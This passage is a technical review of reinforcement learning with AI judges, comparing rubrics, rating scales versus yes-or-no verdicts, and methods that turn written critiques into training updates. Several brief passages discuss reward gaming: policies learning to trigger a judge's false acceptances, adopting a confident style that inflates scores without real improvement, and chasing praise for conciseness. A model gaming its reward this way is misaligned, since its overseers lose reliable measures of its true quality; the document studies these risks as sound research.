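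The correction helped in every row of the table above. At 10% and 20% errors, it raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, which is higher than the 65.7% the model reached with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues think the correction may also work as a kind of regularization. A simpler possibility is that the correction makes the advantages larger and so the penalty relatively weaker, and a weaker penalty might have helped the error-free run too. Comparing the corrected run with one that has a weaker penalty and no correction would help show how much of the gain comes from the correction itself.

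El Mansouri and colleagues also used two real reward models as judges, turning their scores into passes and fails. They estimated error rates of 21.6% false acceptance and 32.4% false rejection for one, and 2.0% and 39.2% for AceMath-7B-RM. These rates give values of 0.46 and 0.59 for the factor 1 − *a* − *b*, so training with AceMath should have worked better, especially as its errors were nearly all false rejections, the less harmful kind. Yet Llama-3.2-1B reached 64.0% on GSM8K with the first judge and only 52.5% with AceMath. The estimated error rates may be inaccurate, since they came from reference answers with deliberately altered numbers instead of the policy's own mistakes. For a real judge, 1 − *a* − *b* is a useful check that training will go in the right direction, but it doesn't reliably rank two acceptable judges.

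A judge's accuracy on open-ended questions was also a rough guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. Lv and colleagues trained reward models on good-or-bad labels and stopped training at different points to get judges of 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy from the 85% judge had a net advantage of 4% over the one from the 75% judge and 25% over the one from the 65% judge. The weakest judge's scores also clustered near 0.5, so its lower accuracy may not be the only reason its policy did worse.

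### Rule-based checkers and AI judges

It matters which kind of error a judge tends to make, because the two kinds have different consequences. A rule-based checker for mathematics compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. It may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", but it seldom accepts a wrong number. Gupta and Joshi report that when such checkers accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science.

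AI judges tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. On MATH-500, according to the same survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The factors are 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model. When a weak model judged responses against rubrics, its false acceptance rate, measured against a panel of stronger models, was 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria. Its false rejection rates were 6.8% and 4.4%.

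AceMath is an exception, and so are many unit tests for code, which are rule-based but accept programs that fail only in untested cases. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the checker tests and who built it. Wrong programs pass when the original author wrote too few tests, while tests written by a language model are often defective and reject correct programs.

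Wrongly accepting some answers doesn't always harm training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on programming problems with naturally weak tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, and close to half of that excess went to programs with real bugs. But wrongly accepted programs did not become more common during training, and accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. The tests still separated good programs from bad ones on average, and the policies did not learn to exploit their weaknesses. A later section covers judges whose false acceptances a policy does learn to trigger.

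### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* is the best-known test of checklists in training. Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 questions in medicine and 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o or o3-mini turned each reference answer into a rubric with an average of about 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One medical rubric required the answer to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so that meeting them raises the score.

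The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them for GRPO. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of judging:

- The judge gives each response a rating from 1 to 10 with no further help.
- The judge gives the same kind of rating but also sees the reference answer.
- The judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and the weighted share is the reward. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.
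- The judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one rating from 1 to 10.

The last design did best, beating direct rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Separate verdicts also improved on the untrained model, but less. These gains over direct rating are therefore evidence for showing a judge the criteria, not for replacing ratings with verdicts. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain comes from the policy learning to produce answers this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain does not have this problem because the questions have fixed answers.

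A smaller experiment helps to separate the causes. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw before giving one rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and response | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
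| A model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference answer was enough to produce two thirds of the gain from 23.9% to 35.9%. Presenting the same knowledge as a rubric added another 4.2 points. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well as the reference answer itself, so listing criteria helps even when it adds no outside knowledge.

In a further comparison, including importance labels and pitfalls in the rubric did not improve the score. The full rubric scored 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. One fixed list of general criteria for all questions, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. A trainer with limited time should therefore write specific and complete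 criteria before adjusting the weights.

Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, a 7B model. However, separate verdicts require about 120 judgments for a question with 16 responses and 7.5 criteria, compared with 16 if each response gets a single rating.

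### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no principles

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia got their criteria from people's comments instead of reference answers. They started with about 40,800 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments on each response. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to go through every comment and extract *principles*, which are qualities that a response either has or lacks. For example, if someone wrote that the code in a response would be better with inline comments, the model might extract "includes inline comments: no".

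Most of the work was discarding unreliable principles. DeepSeek-V3 had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the software dropped any principle whose quotation did not match the comment. Wang and colleagues also removed the 13.8% of cases in which a response only partly satisfied a principle, because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. Finally, they kept a principle only if all three people who had commented on the response raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Three volunteers then checked 126 of the results, and the majority agreed with the extracted verdict in 88.9% of them.

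Wang and colleagues used these data to train a judge that reads a prompt, a response and one principle and answers yes or no. The reward isn't the bare answer but the judge's confidence in it:

$$r = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 60%, the reward is 0.41. At 90% it is 2.20, and at 99% it is 4.60. The verdict becomes a graded score, which separates responses that would all have passed. But the same increase in probability adds more reward near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Moving from 90% to 99% raises the reward more than moving from 60% to 90%, so a large part of the reward may come from making an acceptable response look even more certain to pass.

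They compared this judge with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on preferences between the same responses. Both had to pick the better of two responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test correctness:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Trained on one principle, helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on many principles, tested with accuracy only | 81.9% | 70.9% |
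| Trained on many principles, tested with a fitting one | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Switching from preferences to verdicts on a single principle brought a small gain. On JudgeBench, most of the remaining gain came from telling the judge which principle to apply to each kind of question. A preference model cannot use that information, so the comparison favors the new judge, but being able to take such instructions is also the new judge's practical advantage.

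A second version of the judge, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons before it answers. It scored higher on both tests, at 86.2% and 81.4%. On a third test, which also covers qualities such as clarity and repetition, it scored 83.8%, compared with 91.6% for the version that answers immediately. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because their earlier training rewarded it.

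They then used the reasoning judge to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Each prompt came with one principle, which only the judge saw. On Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 44.0% to 55.6% after training with the reasoning judge and to 47.5% after training with the preference model. On WildBench, another set of user requests, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.3 with the reasoning judge and stayed about the same with the preference model. AI judges graded both tests. The experiment shows that principles drawn from people's comments can produce a strong judge. It doesn't show how much of the policy's gain came from asking yes-or-no questions, because the reasoning judge also reasoned at length while the preference model gave an immediate score.

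## Choosing between a rating and a verdict

A trainer with a list of criteria still has to decide whether the judge should give a yes-or-no verdict on each one or rate it on a scale. Judges agree more with people, and with each other, when they have fewer grades to choose from, which favors verdicts. But in one study that changed only the scale and then trained policies on the results, ratings from 0 to 10 did slightly better.

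Much of the contradiction arises because the two kinds of study measure different things. Agreement usually means that two judges gave the same mark, whereas GRPO needs a judge to rank the responses in a group correctly. A judge can do that while seldom giving exactly the same mark as someone else.

### Why coarser scales bring more agreement

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, tested AI judges on long reports by three AI research assistants. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, and nine experts graded the reports. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Their agreement with the experts, measured by macro F1 (where 1 is perfect), was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to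 tell reports apart.

The judges never answered a yes-or-no question, however. Sharma and colleagues got the two-grade results by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" afterwards, and merging raises agreement even if no judgment improves. Suppose a person and a judge mark the same 100 criteria (the figures are invented):

| Person's grade | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not |
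|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (50) | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Partially satisfied (20) | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Not satisfied (30) | 4 | 7 | 19 |

The F1 for a grade is twice the number of criteria to which both the person and the judge gave that grade, divided by the sum of their totals for it. The F1 is 0.75 for "satisfied", 0.25 for "partially satisfied" and 0.64 for "not satisfied", so macro F1, the average of the three, is 0.55. Merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" turns 13 disagreements into agreements and removes the grade with the lowest F1 from the average. Macro F1 rises to 0.75, about the same increase as in the study, although no mark has changed.

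The middle grade helps to rank responses despite its low F1 of 0.25. Suppose one response partially satisfies a criterion and another doesn't satisfy it at all. If the judge marks them independently at the rates in the table, then with three grades it puts the first response ahead 55% of the time, ties them 31% of the time and reverses them 14% of the time. With two grades, the figures are 39%, 54% and 7%. The third grade doubles the reversals, but it breaks more ties correctly than incorrectly.

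StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a training system that at first gave rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for criteria that were fully, partially or not satisfied. StepFun found that strong judges agreed least, both with each other and with human experts, about "partially satisfied", and worried that this would make the reward unstable. The system now converts every grade to yes or no before computing the reward. A desirable criterion earns points only if it is fully satisfied, and even a partial fault brings the whole penalty. Counting partial grades against the policy in both cases is meant to stop it from earning credit for half-finished work.

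Some of the disagreement that StepFun saw is unavoidable, because a middle grade can be confused with the grade on either side of it, while an end grade has only one neighbor. As is usual with a strict verdict, the conversion also gives no credit for partial progress.

The same effect appears on longer scales. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, study whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. To choose a scale, they had three judges score 30 responses on scales of different lengths:

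| Points on the scale | All three judges gave the same score | Spread between judges, relative to the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

Exact agreement fell by two thirds, from 40.0% to 13.3%, when the scale went from five points to ten, but the relative spread grew by only a fifth. Judges who differ by the same fraction of a scale will give different scores more often when the steps are smaller. The sample is also tiny, since the judges agreed exactly on 12 of 30 responses with five points and 4 of 30 with ten. Pulipaka and colleagues chose five points for judging misuse. They chose three for judging whether a chatbot had used a helpful memory, because people could not reliably check finer distinctions.

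Agreement between people and AI judges does not fall steadily as scales get finer, at least on a measure that gives credit for near misses. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six AI judges score 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average person and the average judge was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. The best scale varied with the task. For example, 0 to 100 worked best for rating the similarity of two sentences, and 0 to 10 for rating chatbot answers. But each task had only 25 items, and both people and judges could use fractions, so the study tested the range of numbers more than the number of available grades. It gives a trainer some reason to prefer a scale from 0 to 5, but no reason to prefer yes-or-no verdicts.

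### Whether ratings train better policies

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* is the most direct test of the two formats in training. It trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using GRPO with eight responses per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. It marked each criterion separately, as true or false or with a whole number from 0 to 10, and the weighted share of the marks became the reward. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models from 0 to 1 on two test sets per subject.

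The policy trained on ratings had the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, it scored higher in seven of eight, and its average lead across all eight was 0.011. With the 3B judge, it scored higher in three of eight. A fair coin tossed 16 times would give ten or more heads 23% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence of a real difference. The 16 comparisons are also not independent, because they come from eight pairs of training conditions, each tested twice. Most differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages did not overlap in only five comparisons, and the policy trained on ratings scored higher in four of those.

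The true-or-false judge also explained itself before answering, while the rating prompt listed the score before the explanation. This order affects training by itself, as the section on errors in critiques describes. The study also trained policies on verdicts that came before the explanation, which makes a fairer comparison. Ratings still beat these verdicts in seven of eight comparisons when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, again by about 0.01 on average, but lost all eight with the 3B judge, by about 0.015. The case for ratings therefore depends on having a capable judge.

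The gains probably came from finer-grained rewards. With true-or-false marks, 26% to 38% of the response pairs in a group had exactly the same reward, and in 2.6% to 8.4% of groups all eight responses did. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of fully tied groups in seven. But tie rates were already fairly low with true-or-false marks, since a single verdict per response would tie at least half of all pairs on average. A weighted sum of several verdicts can take many values, so splitting the judgment into criteria had presumably removed most of the ties already. That may be why ratings added so little.

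Ratings were not consistently more accurate than verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings had lower measured accuracy than its verdicts in all four settings, although they trained better policies. The two accuracy figures are hard to compare because a verdict counted as right only if it matched the majority of three stronger models, while a rating one point away from those models' average still counted as 90% right. The study measured repeatability in the same way, so a change from 6 to 7 lowered the score a tenth as much as a change from true to false. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but this measure favors them, just as exact agreement favors verdicts.

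A test with a larger policy gave a similar result. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, ratings did better than verdicts in three of four comparisons, by 0.004 to 0.024, and worse in the fourth, by 0.010. These differences are between the best scores from each run, with no measure of the variation between runs.

A scale with more values does not always separate responses better. *QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents, first used three grades per criterion, and about half of the scores were close to the maximum. It then had the judge mark each report as a win, tie or loss against a stronger model's report, but nearly every report lost, so the scores bunched at zero. In both cases most responses fell on the same side of every boundary between grades, and finer grades would have helped only if the judge had used them.

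Breaking a tie also helps only if the judge picks the better response. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) combines pass-or-fail rules with broader principles that the judge scores from 0 to 100. On benchmark pairs with a known better response, 41% to 42% of pairs tied on the rules. The average score on the principles favored the better response in 58% to 59% of those ties. This is only slightly better than chance, even though the judge used more than 90 different scores.

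For some tasks, a nearly correct answer is useless, and giving it partial credit can do harm. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compared an exact-match reward with a graded reward based on how many words an answer shared with the correct one. Software computed both, so judge error did not affect the comparison. Average accuracy over five tests was about the same, 48.0% with exact match and 48.2% with the graded reward. The graded reward did better on factual questions but worse on two tests with numerical answers, where a response can share most of its text with the correct answer and still have a wrong digit.

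### What a single cutoff hides

Cole (2026) argues in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that a middle grade is also worth keeping because verdicts can hide changes in the policy. Cole assumes that a judge asked for a yes or no first scores the response on an unreported scale, then answers yes if this hidden score, *S*, is above a cutoff, τ, and no otherwise.

Now suppose that during training every score moves away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance from it:

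$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau)$$

With *d* = 1.5, a response 2 points above or below the cutoff moves to 3 points from it on the same side. No score crosses the cutoff, so no verdict changes. Verdicts also stay the same if *d* is less than 1, which moves all scores toward the cutoff. The reward is therefore the same even if the failing responses have become much worse or the passing ones now only just pass.

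For example, take a hidden scale where a response needs more than 6 to meet a criterion fully and more than 3 to meet it partly. The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and then stretch by a factor of 1.5 around the upper cutoff:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 2 | 31% | 53% | 16% |
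| After | 4.5 | 3 | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The average response has become worse and twice as many responses miss the criterion completely, but the pass rate is still 31%. Only the split between "partly met" and "not met" shows the change.

A little algebra explains why the second cutoff is enough. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the pass rate determines only how many standard deviations the cutoff lies from the mean, *z* = (τ − μ)/σ. That is one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of mean and standard deviation give the same pass rate. A second cutoff supplies a second equation, and the two together give

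$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

The mean follows from either equation. Once both values are fixed, any stretch can be detected, so adding a fourth or fifth grade would provide no more information of this kind. Cole proves the same result for several criteria with correlated scores. Each yes-or-no criterion allows one separate stretch, which cannot be detected even from the complete table of how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

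The proof requires both cutoffs to stay fixed and the scores to follow bell curves before and after the change. If the scores didn't follow bell curves, a change could move them within grades without changing any response's grade.

To test the theorem on realistic data, Cole trained a 4B Qwen3 model with GRPO on MATH problems and on SciBench, a set of college science problems. A fixed judge, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each response one of three grades on seven criteria. Cole fitted the bell-curve model to 8,192 early responses on each problem set, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5 in the fitted model, giving 14 cases. The verdicts necessarily stayed the same in all 14, but the distribution of the three grades changed every time. Given 1,024 responses and exact knowledge of both distributions, a statistical test would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time. A trainer would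 have to estimate the distributions and so would detect the change less often.

On both tests, the cutoffs drifted by more than sampling noise could explain, which would make a real stretch harder to recognize. Each additional grade adds another cutoff that can drift.

Another part of the theory failed on HealthBench. Cole describes ordinary improvement as a rise in one shared quality that lifts all criteria together. On MATH and SciBench, this description predicted later marks better than assuming no change, but on HealthBench it predicted them worse, perhaps because answers to medical questions improve on some criteria and not on others. The argument about stretches doesn't depend on a shared quality, so this failure doesn't undermine it. But HealthBench was the only open-ended task of the three, and trainers need an AI judge most for open-ended tasks.

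No rating scale can distinguish one kind of stylistic change from a real improvement. Suppose the policy learns a confident style that raises the hidden score on every criterion, and raises it most on the criteria that normally respond most to real quality. The scores then match those of a better policy exactly, so even a continuous scale would show an improvement. Only outside evidence, such as known right answers, could reveal the difference. Cole constructed two such policies mathematically, with identical rewards and tables of grades but predicted accuracies 18 percentage points apart. Four searches through responses from training runs found no natural example, so it remains open whether training would produce one.

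Cole recommends at least three grades per criterion, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The evidence supports this for monitoring, but it doesn't show that three grades train a better policy, because the experiments didn't compare policies trained on two grades with policies trained on three. A trainer who shares StepFun's worry about the middle grade can have the judge report three grades, store them for monitoring and merge them into two only when computing the reward.

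### A rule for each criterion

The wording of a criterion deserves attention before its scale does. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the experts on a two-grade scale fell by 19 to 22 points when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria. That drop is about as large as the difference in agreement between two-grade and three-grade scales. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 1 to 3 points.

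After that, the choice depends on what partial satisfaction would mean. Three criteria for the ankle answer call for three different treatments:

| Criterion | How to mark it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct dose | One verdict | A dose that is nearly right may still be dangerous |
| Warns people on blood thinners to ask a doctor before taking ibuprofen | Separate verdicts on whether it names the group and whether it sends them to a doctor | "Partly met" could mean either half |
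| Explains the treatment clearly to a layperson | A rating from a strong judge, or three described grades from a weaker one | Clarity comes in degrees and has no natural parts |

Splitting a criterion is the best option when its middle grade covers several distinct facts, because each new question has a definite answer and the sum of the answers still gives partial credit. With equal weights, *M* verdicts give *M* + 1 possible totals. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that splitting also averages out the judge's noise, much as repeated ratings do, if the errors on different criteria are independent. If each verdict is wrong 10% of the time, averaging three of them cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.30 to 0.17. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it falls only to 0.24.

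The judge should answer the new questions in separate calls. When the 3B judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* marked all criteria for a science answer in one call, the share of tied pairs rose from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. It also answered yes more often, especially to criteria early in the list. Batching the criteria affected GPT-OSS-20B much less. Batching also takes fewer calls, so it may be reasonable with a strong judge.

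As in *RLBFF*, a yes-or-no judge can also supply a graded reward through its confidence. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" directly, so a probability of 0.9 could earn 90% of a criterion's weight. But this probability reflects how confident the judge is that the criterion is met rather than how fully it is met, so a judge that is certain a criterion is only half met should give "yes" a probability near zero.

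If the choice is still unclear, an inexpensive pilot can settle it. The trainer samples eight responses from the current policy to each of 150 or more prompts and has the judge mark every response in both formats, using the same criteria and the same order of explanation and mark. The trainer then computes how often two responses in a group get the same verdict. If such ties are rare, ratings add little. If they are common, people compare one tied pair from each prompt without seeing the marks, and the trainer counts how often the ratings agree with them. With 150 pairs, the 95% interval is about 8 points either way, so 60% agreement would show that the ratings beat chance and 55% would not. People should also compare some pairs that received different verdicts, because ratings that order tied pairs correctly may reverse pairs that the verdicts ordered correctly.

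Ratings that pass this check can then be compared with verdicts in short training runs, with the results scored by a grader that was not used in training. Each format needs several runs because results vary between runs. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the standard deviation across repeated runs was typically about 0.006. With three runs per format, a difference of 0.01 between the averages would therefore be only about twice its standard error.

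## Turning written critiques into training updates

Arithmetic alone can turn a rating or a yes-or-no verdict into a reward, but a language model must first process a written critique. Methods differ mainly in what that model does with the critique. In some, it writes a corrected response that the policy is trained to imitate. In others, it only recomputes how probable each word of the original response should have been. This choice determines how much of the information in the critique affects the policy's parameters.

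### Fine-tuning on revised responses

The oldest method trains the policy on revisions rather than on the critiques themselves. A model reads the question, the response and the critique and writes a revision, and the policy learns to produce that revision from the question alone. Constitutional AI used this method for its first stage in 2022. A helpful but not yet harmless model answered prompts that invited harmful responses. It then criticized and revised each answer several times, each time using a principle picked at random from a list. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revisions before starting reinforcement learning. Its researchers noticed that many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, though the revisions were usually less harmful than the originals. When they asked for revisions without critiques, small models did worse but large ones did about as well, so the content of the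 critiques can't have mattered much for the large models.

Imitation Learning from Language Feedback, which Scheurer and colleagues developed in 2022 and 2023, started from human-written comments. A model produced several revisions for each comment, a second model picked the one that best incorporated the comment, and the policy learned to reproduce it.

For the ankle answer, the critique would lead to a revision that adds the missing warning after the dose. Fine-tuning then weights every token of the revision equally, although most were already in the first answer and only the added warning reflects the critique. The policy also never learns that the first answer was faulty, because that answer isn't in the training data. If the revising model misinterprets the critique, the policy learns to copy the resulting error.

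Fine-tuning on correct revisions does worse than reinforcement learning on tasks with a right answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions. Its average accuracy rose from 32.0% to 35.2% after this fine-tuning, and to 41.2% after GRPO with only pass-or-fail rewards. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods reached 59.5% and 63.8%, respectively.

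### Asking for the well-reviewed kind of response

A trainer can also leave the response as it is and use the critique as its label. ALT, the 2024 method of Abadal Lloret and colleagues that put phrases such as "nontoxic" in front of training examples, is an early case. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* extends the idea to free-form comments. The policy learns to write the response *y* when it sees the question *x* and the comment *c* that the response received. Perfect training would give

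$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the training responses, and the last factor is the probability that the judge gives this response this comment. Suppose the original model includes the warning in 20% of its ankle answers, and the judge writes "Complete and safe" about 90% of those and 5% of the rest. A policy that receives the question together with "Complete and safe" should then include the warning with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, without anyone having to assign the comment a numerical score.

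In the experiments, GPT-5-nano commented on right and wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the answers paired with these comments raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, compared with 30.4% for simple fine-tuning on right answers. A second stage raised accuracy to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO on numerical scores from the same judge. In this stage, the policy answered new questions conditioned on a favorable comment, GPT-5-nano wrote new comments on those answers, and training continued on the new pairs. On three tests of general reasoning, the method scored 47.8% and GRPO 43.9%, but GRPO reached 47.5% when it started from a model already fine-tuned on right answers.

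The policy learned to associate the comments with response quality. On MATH-500, its accuracy was 68.5% when the prompt asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when the prompt asked for one that a reviewer would call incoherent. The model can therefore train on bad responses without copying them when the prompt asks for a good one. Training the policy to write the comment from the response instead failed with comments this brief, leaving accuracy at 9.1%.

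Most of a critique's detail is lost when the policy is prompted. Nobody knows which fault an answer will have before it is written, so the prompt can only ask for something general, such as a clear and correct solution. The remark that the warning belongs right after the dose only helps to label one training example. The method also still depends on numerical scores, since scores from GPT-5-nano determined which comments counted as favorable.

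General comments can also create a feedback loop. When the pool of favorable comments included praise for concise answers, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise and trained on the result. Its answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. The researchers fixed this by removing every comment about length.

### Adding revisions to reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues return to revisions, but put them inside GRPO. They first looked at what GRPO had failed to teach. After training with pass-or-fail rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still got all four attempts wrong on 29% of its training problems. They gave it three kinds of critique on these failures and asked for revisions. They then trained policies with each kind, and the last column gives average accuracy on the eight tests:

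| Critique | Revisions that were right | Failed problems solved | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the solution is incorrect | 2.1% | 7.1% | 44.6% |
| The same, with the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% | 45.3% |
| A step-by-step review of the solution | 36.5% | 55.4% | 47.1% |

The step-by-step review made a large difference to the revisions, but adding the right answer made no difference. This is surprising, since a revision could have copied the answer.

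The training method, Critique-GRPO, has the policy write a group of responses to a question. If none is correct, the policy revises them using the critiques, and the method adds a few of the revisions to the original group, choosing correct ones first. For example, if all eight responses fail, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. Adding one correct revision with a reward of 1 raises the mean to 0.11, which gives the revision an advantage of 0.89 and each failure −0.11. The update treats the revision as a response to the question alone, so the policy has to learn to write it without the critique. The update also gives more weight to tokens in the revision that the policy would have given a low probability.

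The critique adds information to training by making a correct response available at all. The update again loses the information about where the error was, because the advantage of 0.89 applies to the whole revision, including steps the critique did not cover.

The closest version of GRPO without critiques averaged 42.7%. Step-by-step critiques raised that average by 4.4 points, and critiques containing only the verdict that the solution was incorrect raised it by 2.0. Since the second kind adds nothing to the verdict, nearly half of the gain came from giving the policy another try at problems it had failed. Much of the gain also seems to depend on how the trainer uses the revisions. In a breakdown of the method's parts, adding one random revision per group brought 0.6 points, choosing better revisions brought 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens brought 3.1.

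The size of the gain is less certain than it looks from the average, because more than four fifths of the improvement comes from AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, two mathematics competitions with only 70 questions between them. On the other six tests, the gain over GRPO averaged 1.0 point. But a separate team, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison in *MulFeRL* and found that Critique-GRPO beat the same version of GRPO by 2.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.4 with Qwen3-4B.

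A model can improve by training on its own critiques, without a stronger critic. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% after training on its own critiques and 68.3% after training on step-by-step critiques from another model, compared with 63.8% for standard GRPO. As noted earlier, self-critique can help just by adding computation.

MulFeRL, Li and colleagues' own method, reserves critiques for groups in which every response fails. GPT-4o then writes one comment for the whole group, naming the main problem and the steps to fix it. The policy makes eight new attempts with this comment in a fixed slot in its reasoning, and if those all fail too, it gets one more round. What happens next depends on an answer checker:

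- If some of the new attempts are right, GRPO compares them with the wrong ones.
- If all of them are right, GRPO has nothing to compare. A separate loss pairs each one with an earlier failure and raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one, much as direct preference optimization does.
- If none is right, the policy isn't updated.

A bad comment therefore usually wastes computation instead of teaching the model something false. This protection comes from the checker, and it is weaker when the only checker is an AI judge, because the judge that wrote a false comment might also approve the answer revised to comply with it.

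With MulFeRL, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.3% on the eight tests, against 39.6% with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% against 61.2%. Part of the gain may come from extra sampling. A question that keeps failing gets up to 24 attempts under MulFeRL and 8 under GRPO, and the comparison matched the number of training steps but not the number of attempts. A run with the same retries but no comments would separate the effect of the comments from that of the extra attempts. MulFeRL also trains the policy partly with the comment in view, but the model answers users without one, so the scores depend on how well the skill learned with comments carries over to answering without them.

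### Self-distillation

The methods so far use a critique to obtain new text. Self-distillation uses it to reassess the old text. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the policy answers a question and receives feedback. The software then gives the same model the question and the feedback together. The model writes nothing new in this second role, as *self-teacher*. It only assigns a probability to each token of the original answer, now that the feedback is in view. Training moves the policy, which sees only the question, toward the self-teacher's probabilities. The loss is

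$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\Big\|\; \mathrm{stopgrad}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

Here *f* is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position *t*. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. "Stopgrad" holds the self-teacher fixed during the update. Without it, the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

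Hübotter and colleagues show that minimizing this loss amounts to a policy gradient in which each possible token *v* at each position has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

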